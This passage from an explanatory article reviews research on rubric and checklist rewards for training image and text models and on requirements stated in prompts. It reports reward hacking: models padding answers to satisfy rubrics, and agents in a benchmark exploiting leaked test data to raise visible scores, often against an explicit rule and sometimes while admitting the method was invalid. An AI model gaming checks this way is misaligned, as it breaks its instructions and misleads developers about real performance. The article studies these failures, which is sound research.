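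The benefits varied by task. The selective optimiser raised the success rate from 83.5% to 92.2% on product descriptions, but only from 80.3% to 81.0% on travel advice. Checking each requirement separately also costs money. Yang and colleagues gave a conventional optimiser, which uses a single overall score, the same budget as their rewriting optimiser, and it came within 0.2% of it on the only task they tried. Shorter prompts and knowing which requirements fail are therefore stronger reasons to use selective prompts than the gain in the average.

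### A reward in four parts

Developers who train a model can put the missing requirements into the reward instead. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Ban, Hsu and colleagues, tests a detailed version of this for images. The researchers work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images without knowing which models made them. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters, on a reward with four parts:

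| Part | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Predicts which image people would choose | Always |
| Checklist | Checks that the requested content is there | Always |
| Constraint | Penalises additions nobody requested | Only when the prompt is strict |
| Veto | Cancels a high preference score that comes with a known exploit | Only when the exploit conflicts with the prompt |

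The two preference rewards were PickScore and a new model trained on about 5 million Arena votes. For the checklist reward, a language model splits each prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share answered "yes". If there is no bench, "Is the bench red?" counts as a "no" without being asked.

The checklist comes from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In that paper, training FLUX.1-dev only on the checklist raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training only on PickScore lowered the checklist score by 1.1%. Training on both raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, so adding the preference reward didn't reduce accuracy.

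For the newer recipe, a language model compared each trained version's images with the original model's on 1,000 real user prompts. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall change. Where the recipe uses a preference reward, the table gives results with the Arena reward.

| Training reward | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
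| Preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| With constraint on all prompts | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| With constraint on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.562 |
| With strict-only constraint and veto | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Same, but exploit checks added as a reward | 0.526 | 0.473 |

The checklist averages 18 requirements per prompt, but using it alone made the pictures much worse. In the paper's examples, the pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Even a long list of required content doesn't cover how well the model draws it.

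### When a rule against additions empties the background

Training on preference and the checklist together encouraged clutter. One prompt described toys that should appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint was meant to prevent this. Its questions cover explicit prohibitions, required styles, and whether the image is free of prominent objects or scenery that the prompt didn't request.

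That question suits a prompt such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". But for "cat in red moccasins", any garden, sofa or street counts as an addition, so the safest way to pass is to draw the cat against a blank wall. When the researchers applied the constraint to every prompt, it removed harmless scenery along with the clutter, because it forbade everything the user hadn't mentioned.

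The researchers therefore had a language model label each training prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the constraint only to the strict ones, about 31% of the total. To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 400 prompts. Their judgments of whether a prompt was strict matched the model's 89.5% of the time. Of the 120 prompts the model labeled strict, they considered 20 less restrictive, so the constraint would still discourage some scenery that users might welcome.

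Restricting the constraint raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 with Gemini as judge, but only from 0.556 to 0.562 with GPT-5.4. With PickScore as the preference reward, the win rate rose clearly under both judges, from 0.520 to 0.581 with Gemini and from 0.499 to 0.611 with GPT-5.4. The restriction probably helps, but how much depends on the judge and the preference reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, at the best of five checkpoints chosen on the same prompts.

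### Vetoing an exploit

Ban, Hsu and colleagues developed the veto after examining 205 cases in which their best model at that stage had done badly. They found two recurring problems. The model added garbled lettering, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each problem. The lettering detector can work from a single image, while the realism detector compares the new image with the original model's image for the same prompt.

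First, each reward is put on a common scale by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If $z$ is the resulting preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a relevant exploit and 0 otherwise, the corrected score is

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Suppose a picture of a café has a preference score of 1.5 and a checklist score of 0.4. If the constraint doesn't apply, its total reward is 1.9. If the napkins are covered in nonsense words, the veto lowers the preference score to 0 and the total to 0.4. A negative preference score, such as −0.8, would not change. An image without the exploit keeps its score and gets no bonus.

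The alternative in the table's last row rewarded images for passing the detectors. A model can earn that reward by avoiding any object that might carry text, even if the picture is dull. The win rate was 0.526 with this version and 0.635 with the veto, and the gap was nearly as large when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

The veto did no better than using no detectors, which gave 0.642. With the veto, the model won more comparisons for clean lettering and faithfulness to the prompt and fewer for composition. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best result, 0.660.

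Human votes support the recipe as a whole. On Arena's leaderboard, the averaged model scored about 1,202 and the original 1,133, a gap that corresponds to the averaged model winning about 60% of direct comparisons between the two. The researchers didn't enter the versions with the unrestricted constraint or the added reward, so the votes don't show whether those choices mattered.

### Removing thin prompts from training

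The researchers also tried to avoid underspecified prompts during training by using a language model to discard any that were too short or generic to support a vivid picture. It also removed requests to edit an existing image, prompts that depended on obscure names, and prompts that weren't in fluent English. In an early test, a model trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts had a win rate 0.036 lower than one trained on 10,000 filtered prompts.

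This isn't a clean test of underspecification, because the filter removed several kinds of prompt at once and the pools differed in size. Pool size may matter less than it seems, since a full run with the paper's listed settings uses 7,200 prompts (48 at each of 150 steps), fewer than either pool contains. But removing the other kinds of prompt could explain the whole difference in results. For example, a request to edit a missing photograph is useless for training however detailed it is. The filter also kept many prompts that leave room for interpretation, as about a quarter of the remaining ones were labelled open.

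### Rubrics for text

For written answers, developers can give the grader a rubric written for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually from a reference answer. One version of the reward was the weighted share of criteria an answer met, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common errors. In the version that worked best, a judge read the rubric and gave one overall score.

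They trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. In one experiment, they compared several sources of reward:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
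| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and combining the two helped more. General criteria applied to every question, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires.

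However, HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may share their omissions. Gunjal and colleagues also found gains of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which don't have that weakness. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for the weakness directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a similar model on medical questions with rubrics and a strong grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

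The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain why. About 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. By these weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the rubric score and the second removes about 0.2. Even if the model had violated every criterion about errors and unwanted content, its rubric score would still have risen by about 9 points.

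It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or ramble, so adding criteria tends to worsen the imbalance between requirements and prohibitions unless someone deliberately adds prohibitions. The evidence doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and the judges were again language models. Still, the model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, so a developer who checked one rubric against another would have seen only improvement.

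A weak grader adds a separate problem by crediting criteria that stronger judges reject. With GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

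### Criteria that separate the best answers

Rubrics can also be too easy. If several answers meet every criterion, they get the same score even if one is much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why mistakes among high-scoring answers matter most. Under a KL penalty, ideal training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. After training, the share of answers from the top tenth of scores is

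$$\frac{e^{10}-e^{9}}{e^{10}-1} \approx 0.63$$

while fewer than 1% come from the bottom half. A grader that confuses bad answers with terrible ones does little harm, but one that misjudges the top tenth affects most of what the trained model writes.

Their method gives a language model two high-scoring answers and has it add criteria that distinguish them. They then rescore the candidates and repeat with the new top two. Criteria therefore come from actual differences between answers, as they do when people probe outputs without a checklist. The table shows how often the trained model beat a stronger model, Qwen3-8B:

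| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The researchers had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge these comparisons, to rule out disagreement between the two roles. As a result, the win rates don't test for qualities that GPT-4.1 overlooks. On HealthBench, the most refined rubric raised the score from 0.300 to 0.351. This is more independent evidence, though it is subject to the weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues identified.

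Other researchers try to make an imperfect rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't settle on a template that satisfies a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* can't add criteria that nobody wrote, so it addresses a different problem from *Chasing the Tail*.

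### A rule that agents read and break

A system can also ignore a requirement that its prompt states in full. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents data and told them to build a model that predicted as accurately as possible. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one user, appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up a user's earlier results instead of learning a pattern that would work for new users.

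In half of the runs, the prompt included a rule against such shortcuts. Under this rule, a higher score did not count as a success if it appeared to depend on leaked data, duplicates or overlap between the training and test sets, and agents were supposed to discard and report any such result. The overall rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
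|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The rule had some value, since GPT-5.4 improved greatly with it. DeepSeek's increase could be chance. Among 552 matched pairs of runs with clear verdicts, hacking occurred only without the rule in 55, only with the rule in 27, and in both runs in 282. In those 282 pairs, the rate at which agents admitted that the method was invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5% with the rule, but they submitted it anyway. Requiring agents to judge in writing whether each experiment was valid didn't help either.

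Lack of information can't explain these results, since the rule named the shortcuts. But agents still read in the same prompt that the goal was simply to get the best score, and taking a shortcut still improved the visible score. The hidden data reliably exposed the shortcuts. In the tasks of predicting a number, the median gap between visible and hidden error was 1.005 for runs labelled as hacking and 0.012 for the rest, though the judges who assigned the labels had seen the hidden scores.

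Explicit rules may work better in other settings. In a small pilot on a different benchmark, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules against specific kinds of cheating. Agents cheated in four of five runs without the rules and in none of four runs with them. The runs differed in length and in the model the agents were training, so the pilot is only suggestive.

### What to state and what to check

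The evidence favours stating only some requirements in the prompt and checking the output against a broader set. Each instruction in the prompt competes with the others, while a separate check of the output doesn't. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking every known requirement, even those the prompt omits, so that a developer can add one back when a new model stops meeting it by default. The check should also differ from the training reward in more than its wording. Hidden data exposed the shortcuts in BaitBench, and judges without a rubric noticed the padding that the rubric had encouraged.

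Checks have drawbacks too. They find damage only after someone has paid for the training run, and they can't keep a bad answer from a user unless they run on every answer. It therefore makes sense to state requirements that are unusual or apply only sometimes, because models are least likely to infer them, and requirements that would have serious consequences if missed, because late discovery is worst for those.

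Suppose a fifth of travel requests involve crossing a border, and a new sentence in the prompt raises the share of those answers that mention visas from 50% to 95%. That adds 9 visa reminders per 100 travel answers. If the longer prompt also lowers the success rate of 19 other requirements by half a point each, it adds 9.5 other omissions per 100 answers. The average score therefore falls slightly, but most travellers would probably rather miss a few restaurant tips than be turned away at the border.
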